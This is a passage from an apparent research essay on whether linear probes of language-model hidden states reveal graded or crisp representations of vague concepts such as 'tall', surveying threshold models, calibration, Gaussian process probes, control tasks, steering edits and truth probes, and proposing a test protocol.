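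The same shares could come from annotators who all have the same graded concept. Everyone might regard the man of 175 cm as tall to degree 0.16 and say yes with that probability. A mixture is also possible. If each annotator's threshold varies between judgments with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and the annotators' average thresholds differ with a standard deviation of 4 cm, the total standard deviation is again 5 cm, because 3² + 4² = 5². A probe trained on the pooled verdicts would have the same slope in all three cases.

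Majority voting makes the curve steeper. If a different set of 25 annotators judges each man and the researcher keeps only the majority verdict, the effective threshold is the median of their 25 thresholds. That median varies by only about 1.25 cm from man to man, so the slope rises to about 1.4. If the same 25 annotators judge every man, the median is a single fixed height, so the labels are perfectly separable and the slope again grows without limit.

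Recording which annotator gave each verdict can help a researcher distinguish fixed private thresholds from a shared curve. If each annotator has a fixed private threshold, anyone who calls the 175 cm man tall will also call the two taller men tall, so 16% say yes to all three and nobody says yes at 175 cm but no at 185 cm. If annotators answer each question independently using a shared curve, only about 7% say yes to all three, and 2.5% say yes at 175 cm but no at 185 cm.

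Hampton cites an experiment of this kind, in which people judged pairs of colours near the boundary between blue and purple. They violated the order of the colours only 8 times in nearly 6,000 trials, as we would expect if they applied one threshold to both colours. However, seeing both colours at once also made violations easy to avoid. Semantic categories lack an obvious scale, and Hampton found in an unpublished study that people's judgments of two borderline items were effectively independent.

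### The threshold model in psychology

Hampton's threshold model explains people's answers using similarity to a category's typical member instead of height. A person says yes if an item's similarity exceeds her threshold, which can vary between people and occasions. The share of yes answers at a given similarity is therefore the share of thresholds below it. Robins are more typical birds than penguins, but both pass everyone's threshold for "bird".

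The S-shaped curve in McCloskey and Glucksberg's data fits this model, but an average can hide people who don't. Some students might have ignored typicality altogether, and the others would still have produced a rising curve. Verheyen, Hampton and Storms (2010), in *A probabilistic threshold model*, therefore analysed individual answers. They asked 250 students in Leuven whether each of 24 items belonged to each of eight categories, such as furniture, fish and sports. They then fitted the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for aptitude tests:

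P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β − θ)))

Here β is the item's position on a scale, θ is the person's threshold on the same scale, and α is a slope that can differ between categories. The formula has the same form as a logistic probe. It differs from Hampton's original model because, under it, a person with a fixed threshold can still answer differently on different days.

The model fitted the data for all eight categories about as well as it fitted data simulated from itself. The estimated item positions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with typicality ratings from 40 other students, which supports interpreting the scale as a measure of similarity.

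Verheyen and colleagues also tried a version in which everyone shared one threshold. It predicted that people would change their answers between sessions as often as they went against the majority. In McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, up to 36% of answers on middling items went against the majority, but at most 22% changed between sessions. The version with separate thresholds gave 36% and 26%. So at least some of the smoothness in the pooled curve comes from differences between people.

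The 26% is hard to compare with the retest because the Leuven students answered only once. It is the average chance that a student gives the answer that is less likely for her. At that rate, two independent sessions would produce different answers 26% to 38% of the time, which is above the 22% in the original retest and the roughly 18% that another study found with the same items. Students in those studies may have remembered their first answers, or the model may be counting stable personal opinions as randomness. If most people rank hiking above chess as a sport, a student who always counts chess but never hiking will look erratic, even though she may give the same answers next month.

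Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, used a model in which different groups of people could order the items differently. The groups emphasised different attributes of a category, and people within each group still differed in how readily they said yes. A single curve fitted to everyone's answers can therefore slope too gently to describe one person's answers accurately.

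### Averages of sharp responses

Averaging can create the same illusion with a language model. Suppose a researcher asks about every height from 160 to 200 cm in a hundred different wordings. For each wording, the output jumps from 0 to 1 at a single height, and these heights follow the same distribution as the annotators' thresholds. The mean across the hundred wordings then follows the annotators' smooth curve, even though the output for any one wording is always 0 or 1.

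The researcher can detect this by comparing the runs at 180 cm. If half the outputs are 0 and half are 1, each is 0.5 away from the mean and the variance is 0.25. If every run follows the smooth curve, the outputs all lie close to 0.5 and the variance is much smaller, for example 0.0004 if the standard deviation is 0.02.

At other heights the maximum is lower. For outputs between 0 and 1 with mean m, the variance cannot exceed m(1 − m), and reaches that limit only if every output is 0 or 1. At 175 cm the limit is 0.16 × 0.84, or about 0.13. Many real results would fall between zero and the limit. If each run's curve were a cumulative normal with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and the midpoints varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4 cm, the variance at 180 cm would be 0.11. Each run's curve would then be graded, but steeper than the average curve.

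The test requires the model's probabilities rather than sampled answers. Sampled answers are always yes or no, so if half of them are yes, their variance is 0.25 even when the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time. Repeating an identical prompt doesn't help, since it should produce identical probabilities.

The penalty on a probe's weights affects the variance of its outputs by changing its slope. Suppose the readings for a man of 180 cm vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A probe with a slope of 0.16 turns them into outputs with a variance of about 0.0015, while a probe that is nearly a step turns them into zeros and ones with a variance close to 0.25. Plotting the raw scores along the probe direction for each run is safer than relying on the variance. A state that jumps would give two clusters of scores at 180 cm with little between them, and a state that changes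 gradually would give one.

Low variance around 0.5 rules out sharp switching between runs, but the score could reflect either a degree of membership or uncertainty about the verdict. Because a probe's score is a weighted sum, it could also rise smoothly within a single run if a thousand entries of the hidden state each jumped at a different height. The test would correctly show that the sum changes gradually, but not whether the individual entries do.

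### Ramps and steps in single neurons

Neuroscientists have spent a decade on a similar problem. In a standard experiment, a monkey watches moving dots and reports their overall direction with an eye movement. Averaged over many trials, the firing rates of some neurons in the brain's lateral intraparietal area (LIP) ramp up or down as the monkey decides. Many researchers took this ramp to be a running total of the evidence, but a neuron whose firing rate jumped once per trial, at a different moment each time, would have the same average.

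*Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (Latimer, Yates and colleagues, 2015) fitted two models to the individual trials of 40 such neurons. In the ramping model, the firing rate drifts noisily towards an upper bound. In the stepping model, it jumps once to a high or a low level. The stepping model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better. The evidence for stepping was strong in 25 neurons, and the evidence for ramping was strong in 6.

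The variance between trials separated the models much more clearly than the average response did. The stepping model explained 94% of the variation in the average responses, and the ramping model explained 78%. For the variance, the stepping model's R² was 0.40 and the ramping model's was −0.49, which means the ramping model predicted the variance less accurately than a constant would.

Latimer and colleagues also lined up the trials at the moment of each inferred step. The averages then looked flat before and after a sudden jump, but they acknowledged that this alone could not rule out ramping. The same caution applies to lining up a language model's runs at the height where each probe's output crosses 0.5. If the outputs are noisy, this can make a gradual rise look abrupt.

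Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, objected that the comparison was unfair because the stepping model could jump at any time in a trial, while the ramping model had to start at a fixed time. They estimated that the monkeys gathered evidence for only about 70 to 300 milliseconds of trials lasting 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, so a short ramp that started late could look like a step. They also pointed to experiments in which monkeys saw a series of shapes, each a separate piece of evidence. LIP neurons changed their firing by graded amounts after each shape. These changes did not shrink for later shapes, although they should have if many neurons had already made their only jump.

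In their reply, *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* (2016), Latimer and colleagues called these points interesting but "not germane" to their finding that stepping described the recorded spikes better. That is a fair defence of the comparison they ran, but a better ramping model could still change the result. Zoltowski and colleagues built one in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (2019) by adding a minimum firing rate and a curved relation between the ramp and the firing rate. It accounted for roughly as many neurons as stepping did, but for many neurons the fitted ramps were so noisy that they were hard to tell from steps.

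Recording many neurons at once gives a clearer view of single trials. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues recorded up to 203 LIP neurons simultaneously in two monkeys and combined their activity into a weighted sum, much as a linear probe does. On single trials the sum fluctuated instead of rising steadily or jumping once. Its variance between trials grew over time, and the correlations between its earlier and later values were close to those of a random walk with drift. This is good evidence that the population accumulates gradually. Individual neurons might still jump between levels, because, as Latimer and colleagues had noted, population activity can rise gradually if its neurons jump at different times.

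Similar averages can also come from different processes in different brain regions. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that LIP and the superior colliculus, which receives signals from LIP, have similar average activity in the dots task but different dynamics on single trials.

The dispute shows why it is risky to compare only one smooth model with one sharp model. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* mentions a suggestion that different statistical assumptions can reverse the conclusion, even on artificial data whose true source is known. Anyone fitting steps and curves to a language model's runs should therefore first simulate both kinds of run, with realistic noise, and check that the method identifies each correctly.

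### Calibration

A probe is well calibrated if its outputs match the frequencies of the labels. For example, 70% of the items to which it gives 0.7 should have the label "yes". In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) trained logistic probes on the hidden states of two older language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, to predict whether an answer to a question was correct. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three sets of questions, while the model's own answer probabilities were poorly calibrated on two of them. Liu and colleagues note that the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on many labelled examples and the models were given none.

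In that study an output of 0.7 has a clear meaning, because each answer is either correct or incorrect. For a vague concept, calibration has a different target. Suppose a share q of the verdicts at a certain reading are "yes". The average loss there is

−q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals q. Training therefore pulls the output towards the share of yes labels. If the labels come from annotators with thresholds centred on 180 cm, a well-calibrated probe gives a man of 180 cm an output of 0.5. If they come from a stricter group with thresholds centred on 184 cm, it gives him 0.21. With majority labels from a fixed panel, it gives nearly everyone 0 or 1. The network is the same each time.

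Recalibrating a probe can also change its slope. A standard method multiplies every score by a constant, chosen to match the label frequencies in new data. If a researcher used the first group's individual verdicts to recalibrate the steep probe, which has a slope of 2.0, the constant would be about 0.17 and the new slope 0.34, but the order of the scores would not change. A probe can be well calibrated without having learned anything about height. If half the labels are "yes", a probe that outputs 0.5 for every man is perfectly calibrated.

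Hampton gives a reason for sometimes using the share of yes answers to measure degree of membership, though the two are different. When people judge how far a word applies, they may be estimating how many other speakers would agree to use it. If so, a calibrated probe trained on verdicts from a representative sample of speakers would come close to measuring membership. However, the probe could learn the whole curve from those verdicts and take only the man's height from the network.

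## Tests that separate graded representation from artefacts

Each test rules out some artefacts but not others, so a researcher needs several. The easiest tests to run change only the probe's training targets.

### Probes that avoid a single cut

A researcher can avoid choosing an arbitrary cutoff for "tall" by fitting a linear regression that predicts height in centimetres from hidden states. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, used this method for six numeric properties, including birth year, population and elevation. For each property, they asked Llama 2 13B about roughly 1,000 well-known people or places, then used the hidden states to predict the number the model gave as its answer. The regressions explained at least 79% of the variation (R² = 0.79) for every property except elevation, where they explained 43%. The regressions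 failed when Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the numbers or replaced the hidden states with random vectors, so the method was not flexible enough to fit any data at all.

A high R² does not by itself show that a state is graded. If men's heights are spread evenly from 150 to 210 cm, a probe can predict height with an R² of 0.75 from a state that only jumps from 0 to 1 at 180 cm. Plotting the predictions against height reveals the jump, because they form two flat groups instead of a rising line. R² also depends on the range of heights. If a network stores height with a 5 cm error, the R² is 0.92 for men between 150 and 210 cm, but only 0.57 for men between 170 and 190 cm.

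Results also depend on the kind of text. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports an R² above 0.998 for the magnitude of numbers in artificial data, but 0.51 for numbers in scientific papers, where they play many more roles. A direction found for one scale may not work for another. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) found separate directions for sizes, digits and months in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

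Regression removes the cut, but it can only find height. To study "tall", the researcher needs people's judgments, and she can keep them graded by using an ordinal probe. Suppose raters say how well "tall" fits each man on a scale from 1 to 5. The probe computes one score s, as an ordinary linear probe does, and learns four thresholds θ₁ < θ₂ < θ₃ < θ₄, where

P(rating > k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − θₖ)))

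*Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model* (2026) uses this formula for ten levels of sentiment. Adding 1 to the sum of the probabilities gives the expected rating. On a five-level scale with thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, a score of 0 gives an expected rating of 3. Raising the score from 0 to 2 adds 0.95 to the expected rating, but raising it from 4 to 6 adds only 0.27, because the scale ends at 5. A researcher who plotted expected ratings might mistake this flattening for a membership curve, so it is better to plot the score, s.

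The thresholds still come from the raters, and a stricter group would raise all four. The formula uses the same direction for every threshold, so it can't represent a separate state for "neither". *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) avoids this restriction by using a classifier with separate weights for each of four grades of evidence, and computing the expected grade afterwards. If such a classifier predicted the middle ratings of "tall" much better than the ordinal probe did, the hidden states would contain information about borderline men besides their position on a line.

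Asking for a rating can affect the hidden states. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) trained linear probes to recover ordered labels from models that process images and text. When the prompt specified the scale and answer format, rank correlation with the labels was at least 0.756 for every model and dataset. With a neutral prompt, it was 0.26 to 0.37 on one dataset. A researcher who puts a five-point scale in the prompt may therefore find an order that the model would not otherwise have computed at that point.

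Soft labels record the share of raters who answered yes to the original yes-or-no question. A man of 180 cm might get 0.5 instead of an arbitrary "yes". If every man has the same number of raters, training on these shares gives the same probe as training on all the individual verdicts, because the average loss is identical. Soft labels improve on majority votes, which discard the disagreement, but the probe's slope still depends on how much the raters disagree.

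### Training on clear cases only

The researcher can train the probe only on men under 165 cm and over 195 cm, then keep it fixed and score the men in between, so that labels on borderline men don't shape the curve. McKenzie and colleagues also trained their high-stakes probes on clear cases, but they discarded the conversations in between instead of scoring them.

The score w·h + b is linear in the hidden state, so if it jumps at 180 cm, the hidden state must jump there too. The researcher should therefore look at the raw score instead of p.

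A partial jump in the probe's score is harder to interpret. Suppose a network has one entry that rises evenly from −1 at 160 cm to 1 at 200 cm, and another that is −1 below 180 cm and 1 above it. The two entries are identical for men of 160 and 200 cm, so a probe trained only on those men can't distinguish them. If the probe is trained with a penalty on large weights, it weights both entries equally, and half of the score's total rise occurs at 180 cm. If the second entry went from −2 to 2 instead, the jump would make up 80% of the rise. The size of the jump therefore depends on the scale of the entries, even though the network has both a graded entry and a stepped one in each case.

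A probe trained only on clear cases can also miss a state altogether. A state for "neither" is 0 for both short men and tall men, so it doesn't help tell them apart, and nothing in training pushes the probe to give it any weight. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a probe for a model's confidence won't learn to recognise uncertainty if the model is confident about every training example. To find either kind of state, the researcher has to include borderline men in the training data.

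### Gaussian process probes

An ordinary probe outputs a single probability for each hidden state, with no measure of how uncertain that probability is. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) explains that such a predictor uses a single hypothesis, so it can't represent uncertainty about which hypothesis is right. Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, replaced the single classifier with a distribution over possible classifiers.

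Two different situations might leave a person about 60% sure that a word applies to something. In McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment, about 60% of people said that an olive is a fruit. Nobody needed more examples of fruit, so the difficulty lies in the concept. In the other situation, someone sees an olive in a martini glass and hears that it is a "blicket". She may be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket too, but only because she has seen one example and doesn't know what the word covers. An ordinary probe could output 0.6 in both situations.

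A Gaussian process probe gives a range of probabilities for each item, one from each classifier that remains plausible after training. Two items can both have an average of 0.5 for different reasons. If nearly all of an item's probabilities are close to 0.5, the labels on similar items are mixed. If half are close to 0 and half close to 1, the probe has too few examples to choose between classifiers.

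The method starts with a Beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1 with two parameters that work like counts of "yes" and "no". Both begin at the same small value, and each label adds a fixed amount to one of them. Wang and colleagues used a starting value of 0.1 and added 5 per label. For labels on exactly the same hidden state, the Beta distributions are as follows:

| Labels seen | Beta parameters | Average probability | Standard deviation | Average label entropy |
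|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| One yes, one no | 5.1, 5.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Ten yes, ten no | 50.1, 50.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The actual method approximates these distributions with two Gaussian processes, one for evidence of "yes" and one for evidence of "no". They spread each label's influence to other hidden states according to how similar those states are to the labelled one, which depends mainly on the angle between the vectors. Each plausible classifier is a linear function of the rescaled hidden state, followed by the logistic function, so the method is closely related to the linear probe.

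Wang and colleagues report three numbers for each item. "Judged probability" is the average in the table. "Episteme" measures how concentrated the distribution is, and rises as the probe receives more relevant labels. "Alea" is the average label entropy in the last column, which measures how mixed the labels would still be if we knew the right classifier. Its maximum is ln 2, about 0.69.

Alea depends on the starting value when labels are scarce. With a starting value of 1 instead of 0.1, every probability would be equally likely before the probe had seen any labels, and alea would be 0.5. A researcher therefore shouldn't interpret alea unless episteme is high.

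For the olive, the probe gave a judged probability of 57% for "fruit", with an episteme of 2.3 and an alea of 0.63. For "blicket" it gave 91%, with an episteme of 0.49 and an alea of 0.22. In a test with photographs, a rabbit got 0.96 after one example, another rabbit labelled "yes". The figure fell to 0.6 after a dog labelled "no" was added, and to 0.37 after another rabbit labelled "no".

The main experiments used artificial images of coloured shapes. Wang and colleagues grouped ten colours into "warm" and "cool" and eight sizes into "small" and "large", and trained three image networks on different combinations of these categories and the four shapes. Their probe achieved about the same AUROC as ordinary linear probes, and both needed as few as ten labelled examples for the colour concepts. One network represented colour well even though its training labels covered only shape and size.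 It probably needed colour to separate the shapes from the background.

To make a concept fuzzy, they randomly changed some positive labels to negative, so that a positive example kept its label with probability 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They compared their method with an ensemble of 100 linear probes, each trained on a random sample of the labelled examples. The judged probabilities from the Gaussian process probe correlated much more strongly with the true label probabilities, whatever the number of examples. When the true probability was 0.5, the ensemble gave extreme outputs once it had eight or more examples, while the Gaussian process probe's outputs clustered around 0.5 as episteme rose. The ensemble's outputs could still average about 0.5, because roughly half were near 0 and half near 1, but its output for any single image was misleading.

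The experiment also shows how badly a fixed threshold can do. When positive examples kept their labels only a quarter of the time, the Gaussian process probe's AUROC was still almost 1, but its accuracy was about 50% because it correctly gave most positive images a probability below 0.5.

These results show that the method can recover noise in the labels, but not that it can find vagueness in a network, because the network was identical at every level of noise. Wang and colleagues describe alea as a measure of how fuzzy a concept is to the model, but a researcher could raise it by hiring annotators who disagree more. The noise also affected all positive images equally, whereas people disagree mostly about borderline items. A sharp cutoff in the labels, such as 180 cm for "tall", can look fuzzy too, since the model's hidden states for men of 179 and 181 cm are similar but their labels are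 opposite.

For "tall", the method can show whether an output of 0.5 at 180 cm is due to a shortage of examples. If the researcher adds many labelled men of about that height and the output stays at 0.5 while episteme rises, the labels at that height are mixed. She still has to find out whether the network treats those men differently from others.

*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) separates fuzziness from lack of knowledge by giving a model an output for each. It trains the fuzziness output on how much annotators disagreed, so this measure also comes from annotators. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) compares Bayesian and ordinary linear models that predict each layer's hidden state from the layer before. It uses them to estimate how likely the language model's answer is to be correct, not whether a concept is vague.

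### Control tasks and input baselines

None of these probes rules out memorisation, since a probe with enough weights can fit even random labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed also training the same probe on random labels. They studied parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word.

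Selectivity is the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real task is therefore poor evidence that ELMo represents anything the linear probe missed. Shrinking the network's internal layer from 1,000 to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

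*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity because "love" can be a noun or a verb, while a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the two tasks differ in more than randomness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a randomly initialised model, so control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe.

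For "tall", the researcher could give each height a random label, such as "yes" for every man of 171 cm and "no" for every man of 172 cm. A probe that learned these labels would be recognising individual heights. Testing only on heights missing from the training data prevents the probe from benefiting from this. But the three researchers who cut their labels at 170, 180 and 190 cm would all get high selectivity, so this control doesn't detect arbitrary boundaries.

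It is more useful here to shuffle labels only among examples that share the feature a probe might rely on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem. A probe might have relied only on a hidden state's position in the text, so one control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. For "tall", a researcher could shuffle the verdicts among men of the same height but different comparison classes. A probe that reads only height would do equally well on the shuffled labels, so any advantage on the real labels must come from something else.

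A probe may be responding to a side effect of the data instead of the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *PROBING THE PROBES*, trained probes on an image network to recognise 148 kinds of object, such as horses. They then collected images without horses that the horse probe had wrongly classified as horses, and trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples. They did the same for the other objects. The second probes had never seen an example of the real object, but they recognised it with 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for the ordinary probes. Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy may therefore come from features that accompany the object, such as fields around horses. Similarly, a probe for "tall" could rely on mentions of sport if they are more common in prompts about tall men.

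A baseline trained only on the input tests whether a probe's accuracy depends on the network. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) trained probes on each layer of a network that plays the board game Hex, and also on the raw board. As a control, they shuffled the cells of every board by the same random rule, which kept the information but removed the meaningful patterns. For "tall", the baseline is a logistic regression on the height and comparison class stated in the prompt.

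A hidden state can't contain more about Tom than the prompt does, so a good enough baseline will always match the probe on people's labels. The comparison is more informative if both predict the model's own answers. Suppose two wordings give the same height and class, but the model calls Tom tall in only one. The baseline has to predict the same answer for both, so a probe that predicts the difference has found something specific to the model.

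### Changing the comparison class

To test whether a probe's reading tracks more than height, the researcher trains the probe on men in general, keeps it fixed, and applies it to jockeys and basketball players who are 180 cm tall. If the reading tracks membership in "tall", it should be higher for the jockeys and lower for the basketball players than for men in general of the same height.

The direction of the change matters because "basketball" is also associated with tall people. If the reading only reflected that association, it would rise for basketball players, but if it reflected the change of comparison class, it should fall. The two explanations also predict opposite changes for jockeys.

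A reading may also shrink or grow when the prompt gets longer. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measured the distance between a model's hidden states for true and false statements, and found that adding context often increased it. These changes did not necessarily go with changes in the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False". To correct for changes in scale, the researcher can include men of 140 and 230 cm, who should be clear cases in any class, and express each reading as a fraction of the distance between their readings.

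If the reading for the basketball player falls only partway, the probe may have mixed height with membership, as it did with the two entries that agreed on every clear case. Training the probe on clear cases from two classes separates height from membership. A 180 cm jockey is tall for a jockey, but a 185 cm basketball player is not tall for a basketball player, so ranking them by height alone gives the wrong order. The researcher should then test the probe on a third class, such as gymnasts, because the training labels already cover the first two.

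The model's answers are another check. *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (2023) asked how strong, on a scale from 0 to 100, an athlete must be for "Jack is strong" to be true. It compared a language model's distribution of thresholds with people's, with and without a stated comparison class. If a model's threshold for "tall" is the same for jockeys and basketball players, there is little reason to expect its hidden states to encode a class-dependent meaning of the word.

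### Moving the hidden state

All of these tests could succeed on information that the network never uses. To test whether it does, the researcher adds a small multiple of a direction to the hidden state, runs the remaining layers as usual, and records the answer. She then repeats this, increasing the multiple in equal steps.

Heinzerling and Inui edited a model's internal state along the directions their regressions had found. The unedited model correctly answered that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. As they moved the state upwards along the "birth year" direction in ten steps, the answer stayed at 1902 for two steps, changed to 1929, then stayed at 1932 for three steps and at 1941 for the last four. In the other direction, it fell to 1882, then to 1619, and later rose to 1888. The rank correlation between the size of the edit and the year was still 0.91. For the population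 of the town of Zittau, the answer jumped from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion.

Plateaus and jumps in a model's answers don't show that a concept is crisp, because they also appear in answers about years, even though years have no sharp categories that would explain them. When asking a model "Is Tom tall?", the researcher should record the probabilities of "yes" and "no", since these can change smoothly even when the most probable answer switches.

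The probability of "yes" is a nonlinear function of the log-odds, ln(P(yes)/P(no)). If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers and each step of the edit raises the log-odds by 1, the probability of "yes" rises by 0.23 between log-odds of 0 and 1, but by only 0.07 between 2 and 3. With larger steps, a steady rise in log-odds can look like a sharp switch in probability. Plotting the log-odds removes this effect, but the layers between the edit and the output could also turn a gradual change into a sharp one.

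The precise question "Is Tom taller than 180 cm?" can also serve as a control here. If the same edits make the log-odds jump for this question but rise gradually for "Is Tom tall?", the later layers can produce a sharp boundary but don't apply one to "tall". The researcher should also try edits of the same size in random directions, since any large edit may disrupt the model.

The direction that classifies best may also be the wrong one to move a hidden state along. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguish the direction n that best separates "yes" from "no" from the direction t along which a state must move to change from one to the other. The two directions are the same if the network stores other features at right angles to t, but may differ otherwise.

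Suppose a network stores how tall Tom counts as, T, along (1, 0) and his weight, W, along (1, 1). The hidden state is then (T + W, W). To read T without interference from weight, a probe has to subtract the second entry from the first, so the probe's direction n is (1, −1). But adding (1, −1) to the hidden state raises T by 2 and lowers W by 1, so a change in the model's answer might be due to either. Moving along the direction t = (1, 0) changes only T.

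Schouten and Bloem tried to find n and t separately, using pairs of statements with opposite truth values, but they report that they failed. Their equations forced the two directions to be the same. For "tall", the researcher can estimate t by averaging the differences in hidden states between prompts that differ only in Tom's height, and read the result with a separately trained probe. This works only to the extent that changing the height leaves other features unchanged, and a model may well also represent a taller man as heavier.

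Even a direction built from average differences may have little effect. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 17 concepts in three language models, using the difference between the average hidden states of positive and negative passages as the direction. Directions that detected a concept well did not reliably control it in the text the models wrote. As the edits along these directions got larger, some concepts became steadily more common, some levelled off early, and the rest rose and fell irregularly. The network may still use the information when an edit has no effect, since the direction, the layer or the token position may be wrong. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a direction is also inconclusive, because the same information may be available along another one.

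### A protocol for "tall"

A researcher can combine these tests as follows:

1. Write prompts that state heights from 140 to 230 cm in many wordings, for men in general and for several comparison classes. Add prompts that say only that Tom is either 160 or 200 cm tall. Set aside some wordings, heights and one comparison class for testing.
2. At each layer, fit a regression to height and a probe that separates clearly tall from clearly short men. Fit another probe that separates borderline men from both clear groups, to find a state for "neither" or for the amount of uncertainty. Train all three on shuffled labels as well.
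3. Fit the borderline probe again with other bands of height, such as 150 to 158 cm, in place of the borderline region. If it works equally well everywhere, the network probably has a detailed code for height and nothing special in the middle.
4. Plot the raw scores for each wording separately, check the variance between wordings, and compare the result with a threshold sweep.
5. Apply the fixed probes to the comparison class set aside for testing, and to the prompts with an unknown height before and after stating that Tom is 200 cm tall.
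6. Move the hidden state in equal steps, and record the answers to "Is Tom tall?", "Is Tom taller than 180 cm?" and "How many centimetres tall is Tom?"

As when fitting steps and curves, the researcher should first try the analysis on artificial data, here hidden states built to fit each hypothesis.

The table gives the result that each of the five hypotheses predicts, with separate rows for the two forms of uncertainty.

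| What the state encodes | Reading from 160 to 200 cm | 180 cm, when Tom becomes a basketball player | "Either 160 or 200 cm", then 200 cm | Effect of moving the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Rises evenly | Stays the same | Middling, then high | Changes both the verdict and the stated height |
| Membership degree | S-shaped curve | Falls | Middling, then high | Changes the verdict gradually, but not the stated height |
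| Uncertainty: probability of "tall" | S-shaped curve | Falls | Middling, then high | Changes the verdict gradually, but not the stated height |
| Uncertainty: amount | Peaks in the middle | Falls | High, then low | Makes the verdict more or less decided |
| "Neither" | High and flat in the middle only | Falls | Low both times | Makes the answer "borderline" more or less likely |
| Crisp category | Jumps at one height | Falls if it was high | Unclear, then high | Switches the verdict abruptly |

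The rows for membership degree and the probability of "tall" are identical, so these tests can't tell the two apart. To do that, the researcher needs the conjunction test on the man who is both borderline tall and borderline bald.

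## Changing what counts as true to see whether the boundary moves

In the height example, moving the cutoff in the labels moved the probe's threshold, although the network stayed the same. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on sixteen open models, with "true" in place of "tall". They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. They then moved some statements that are neither true nor false into the "true" group, retrained the probe, and counted how many ordinary true statements it classified differently. Representational stability is the extent to which these classifications stay the same after the relabelling.

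The statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. About half of them contained "not".

| Type | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| True | The city of Surat is located in India. | Hoagy is a synonym of an Italian sandwich. |
| False | The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic. | Decalogue is an astronomer. |
| Invented | The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates. | Dostab is a scencer. |
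| Fictional | The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean. | Snozzberry is a type of berry. |

A program generated the invented names by imitating the letter patterns of real ones, and database and web searches were used to remove any that already existed, so the models had probably never seen them. The models had probably seen many of the fictional names in training, since these came from films, novels, games and constructed languages such as Dothraki.

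### A probe for true, false and neither

Dies and colleagues used the sAwMIL probe from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026). It replaces the simpler mean-difference probe from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). The mean-difference probe's direction runs from the average hidden state of false statements to the average for true ones.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to three assumptions behind most probes for truth. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single axis, which forces a probe to place a sentence with made-up words, such as "Dostab is a scencer", somewhere between them. The second is that the researcher's labels match what the model has learned, although the model may never have seen some true facts. The third is that reading only the last token is enough, although the signal may be strongest at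 an earlier one.

To avoid relying on the last token, sAwMIL treats a statement as a collection of hidden states, one per token. Training the part that recognises true statements takes three steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier that tries to give at least one token in every true statement a high score, and every token in the other statements a low score.
2. Keep the highest-scoring tokens from the true statements as positive examples, but only if they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Label all other tokens negative.
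3. Fit a second linear classifier to these individual tokens.

The same procedure produces a classifier for false statements and another for statements that are neither true nor false. The last stage rescales the three classifiers' scores and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1.

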